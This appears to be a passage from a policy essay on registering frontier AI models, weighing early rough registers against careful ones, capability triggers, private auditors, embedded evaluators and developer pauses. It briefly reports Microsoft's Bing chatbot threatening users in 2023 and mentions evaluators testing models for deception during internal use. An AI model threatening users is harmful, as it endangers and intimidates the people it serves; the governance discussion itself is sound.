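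Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Their examples of process rules include registering frontier models, whether or not the developer plans to release them.

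Waiting for evidence may not work if the companies that hold it have reasons to keep it private. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because a memo can help the other side win a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, which is relevant but doesn't make the statement wrong.

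The two groups disagree less about registration than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a registry for capable models "might improve transparency". Narayanan and Kapoor include transparency requirements and incident reporting among policies that would help however AI develops. They object mainly to licences and limits on release. Newsom signed a lighter law a year after his veto. Three months before he signed it, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had counted predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, alongside observed harms.

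Critics also care how a government creates a register. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A register passed by a legislature does fairly well on these tests, particularly if developers can go ahead without permission. The federal survey of 2024 does worse because it rested on an executive order and the Defense Production Act.

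Critics also fear that registration will lead to licensing. Casper and his coauthors reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how a democracy should work. That is a fair reply about the information, but the fear has some basis. McKernon and colleagues list developing new regulation as one of a registry's four purposes, and a legislature that has already banned unregistered models can turn registration into licensing by adding a condition for registration. One safeguard is an expiry date. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let its federal rules lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed them.

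### What decides it

The most important question is whether a rough register speeds up the careful one or gets in its way. Suppose the rough one opens H months before the careful one would have, and covers a share r of the models that officials care about. The careful one covers a larger share, c. If starting with the rough one delays the careful one by d months, the early start is still worthwhile if

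r × H > (c − r) × d

The left side is the coverage gained by starting early, and the right side is the coverage lost because the better register arrives late. New York needed about 12 months once it had decided on a register, while the EU needed 38 months for its duties on large models, so a head start of 26 months is plausible. If the careful register covers 80% of the important models, the limits are:

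| Share covered by the rough register | Longest delay to the careful one that is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9 months |
| 40% | 26 months |
| 60% | 78 months |

These limits are somewhat generous, because coverage is probably worth more later, when models are more capable. The shares are invented, but the calculation shows that even a poor register is worth opening early if governments can replace it on schedule.

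The historical evidence is mixed on whether an early register delays a better one. China's register of algorithms helped it add generative AI quickly, so starting early probably sped up the next version. In the United States, Congress took 40 years to strengthen the chemicals act. The drug law of 1938 gave officials only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, according to *Certified Safe*, and Congress didn't extend this to 180 days until 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects. The Chinese regulator could write its second rule itself, while the American agencies needed Congress to act. An early register is therefore a safer choice if an agency can amend it, or if the law sets a date for the next version.

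The answer also depends on what other duties officials attach to registration. Casper and colleagues point out that covering a harmless model by mistake matters little if its developer only has to register. A licensing authority that makes the same mistake can keep a useful product off the market, so the case for waiting gets stronger with each added duty.

False confidence is harder to measure. The recent American laws don't seem to have made legislators complacent. New York lawmakers proposed a second version of the RAISE Act, with independent audits, before the first had taken effect, and Illinois included audits in its law. But AI was constantly in the news in 2026, and once attention fades, an AI register could end up as uninformative as the American chemical inventory.

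### Designs that save time

Governments have options besides an early, rough register and a late, careful one. Several designs could reduce how long it takes to set up a register, inform officials about a model, or correct an outdated threshold.

| Design | Delay it could shorten | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Register developers first and models later | Setting up the register | The US drone register |
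| Cover companies by revenue or spending | Correcting an outdated threshold | The $500 million revenue test in California and New York |
| Start duties when a stated capability appears | Setting up the register, and correcting a threshold | Extra US unemployment benefits |
| Make buyers and cloud providers refuse unregistered models | Hearing about a model | Medical journals' refusal of unregistered trials |
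| License private auditors | Setting up the register, by supplying staff | Audits of company accounts |
| Embed evaluators in companies | Hearing about a model | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |

A government could start with a list of developers, which it could probably open within a few months because names and addresses change slowly and companies already know them. Officials would learn little from the list, but it would give them someone to send legal papers to. McKernon and colleagues note that corporate registration has the same function and is often the first step in enforcing other rules. The danger is that the government never goes on to collect fuller information. The EU avoided this with chemicals by setting legal deadlines for the full entries, and New York could do the same for information about models.

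ARI would limit federal rules to a handful of well-resourced developers. A test for these developers could use revenue or total spending on AI. A spending test would also cover a rich developer that sells nothing, which a revenue test would miss. Either test would continue to identify the companies at the frontier as training methods change.

Neither would detect a small company that matches an older frontier model. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year and a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, a capability that cost $70 million to train would cost about $4 million two years later. A spending test therefore works best if governments care mainly about the newest capabilities. Companies might also split their spending between affiliates, so the law would have to count the affiliates' spending together.

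**Capability triggers.** Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific new ability, with policy responses. A legislature could go further and pass a law that takes effect only when the ability appears. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous might still agree on what to do when it does. Similarly, extra unemployment benefits in the United States start automatically when a state's unemployment gets high enough.

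AI has no measure comparable to the unemployment rates that governments publish every month. METR's tests stopped giving reliable results for the longest tasks, and Barnett notes that benchmark scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. A developer that controls the tests could also dispute whether its model has reached the trigger. Officials would still need a register to know which models to test.

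A dormant law also saves less time if the register has yet to be set up. After amending its law, New York needed roughly nine months to prepare the register and give developers time to use it. If a state began this work only when a dangerous ability appeared, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow almost fivefold over those nine months, assuming it doubled every four months. To avoid that delay, the state would need to have the staff and portal ready before the law was triggered.

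McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by relying on customers to refuse unregistered models, with fines as a second measure. Cloud providers could act earlier by refusing to rent out enough chips for a frontier training run until they receive a registration number.

If the office were slow to issue numbers, this system would unintentionally become a licence. China's regulator has 30 working days to issue a number for an algorithm. The same wait would keep a frontier model from customers for six weeks, and the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks. The portal should therefore issue a number immediately, and officials should check the entry afterwards. Refusals also don't affect a company that trains on its own chips and keeps the model for itself.

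A government can use private auditors instead of hiring all its own staff, but it first has to write standards and decide who qualifies. In Illinois, the audits begin a year after the other duties, so they won't speed up the first filings, but they could shorten later checking.

American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, which is a familiar weakness of audits. Enron's auditor approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors. AI also has few people to do audits. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and reports that nobody has settled how to fund them.

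### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside groups have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from a much earlier stage of development. The risk also depends on how well a company monitors its models, which outsiders cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion.

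Embedded evaluators, who work with access close to an employee's, could tell officials about a model months before a duty tied to public release would require the company to report it. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports on 5 October, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without it. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removed only confidential information, and that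 evaluators could say whether it had made major cuts.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR was free to publish the results of its risk assessments. The announcement came 33 days after Amodei's promise, while Commerce took 88 days to send its survey.

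OpenAI has done less. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because those commitments were weaker than Altman's promise.

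CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. A company can also withdraw a voluntary invitation, and a developer that never promised access need not admit anyone. Anthropic had already removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative from its November findings.

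Embedded evaluators would help a register more if a law gave them a small role in it. They could confirm to officials when a training run started, how much compute it used and when staff began using the model. Officials would then no longer have to rely only on the developer's word, and few trade secrets would be revealed to the public.

### Slowing development instead

A government could also gain time if developers moved more slowly. Some did briefly in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause and promised to resume only when it had better safeguards.

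Two weeks is about 2% of the 22 months that New York needed. In September, Amodei hoped for an "extra year or two". One year would have been enough for either of China's rules or for California's SB 53, and two would have covered New York's register from the first bill to the first possible penalty. Even two years would not have been enough for the EU, which needed 38 months.

Development wouldn't have to stop. At half speed, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow less than sevenfold during New York's 22 months, instead of 45-fold, as a four-month doubling time implies.

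A pause by one company doesn't slow the frontier much if its rivals continue. In a joint slowdown, each company would want proof that the others were complying. Barnett points out that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow development as to stop it. Compute reporting would therefore have to come before a verifiable slowdown. Governments would also have to use the extra time from a slowdown, but CNBC reports that President Trump intends to leave the companies largely to regulate themselves.

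A long slowdown would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. That is a large loss to accept just to gain time to set up a register that costs a few million dollars a year, so supporters of a slowdown need to show that the extra time would also make AI safer in other ways.
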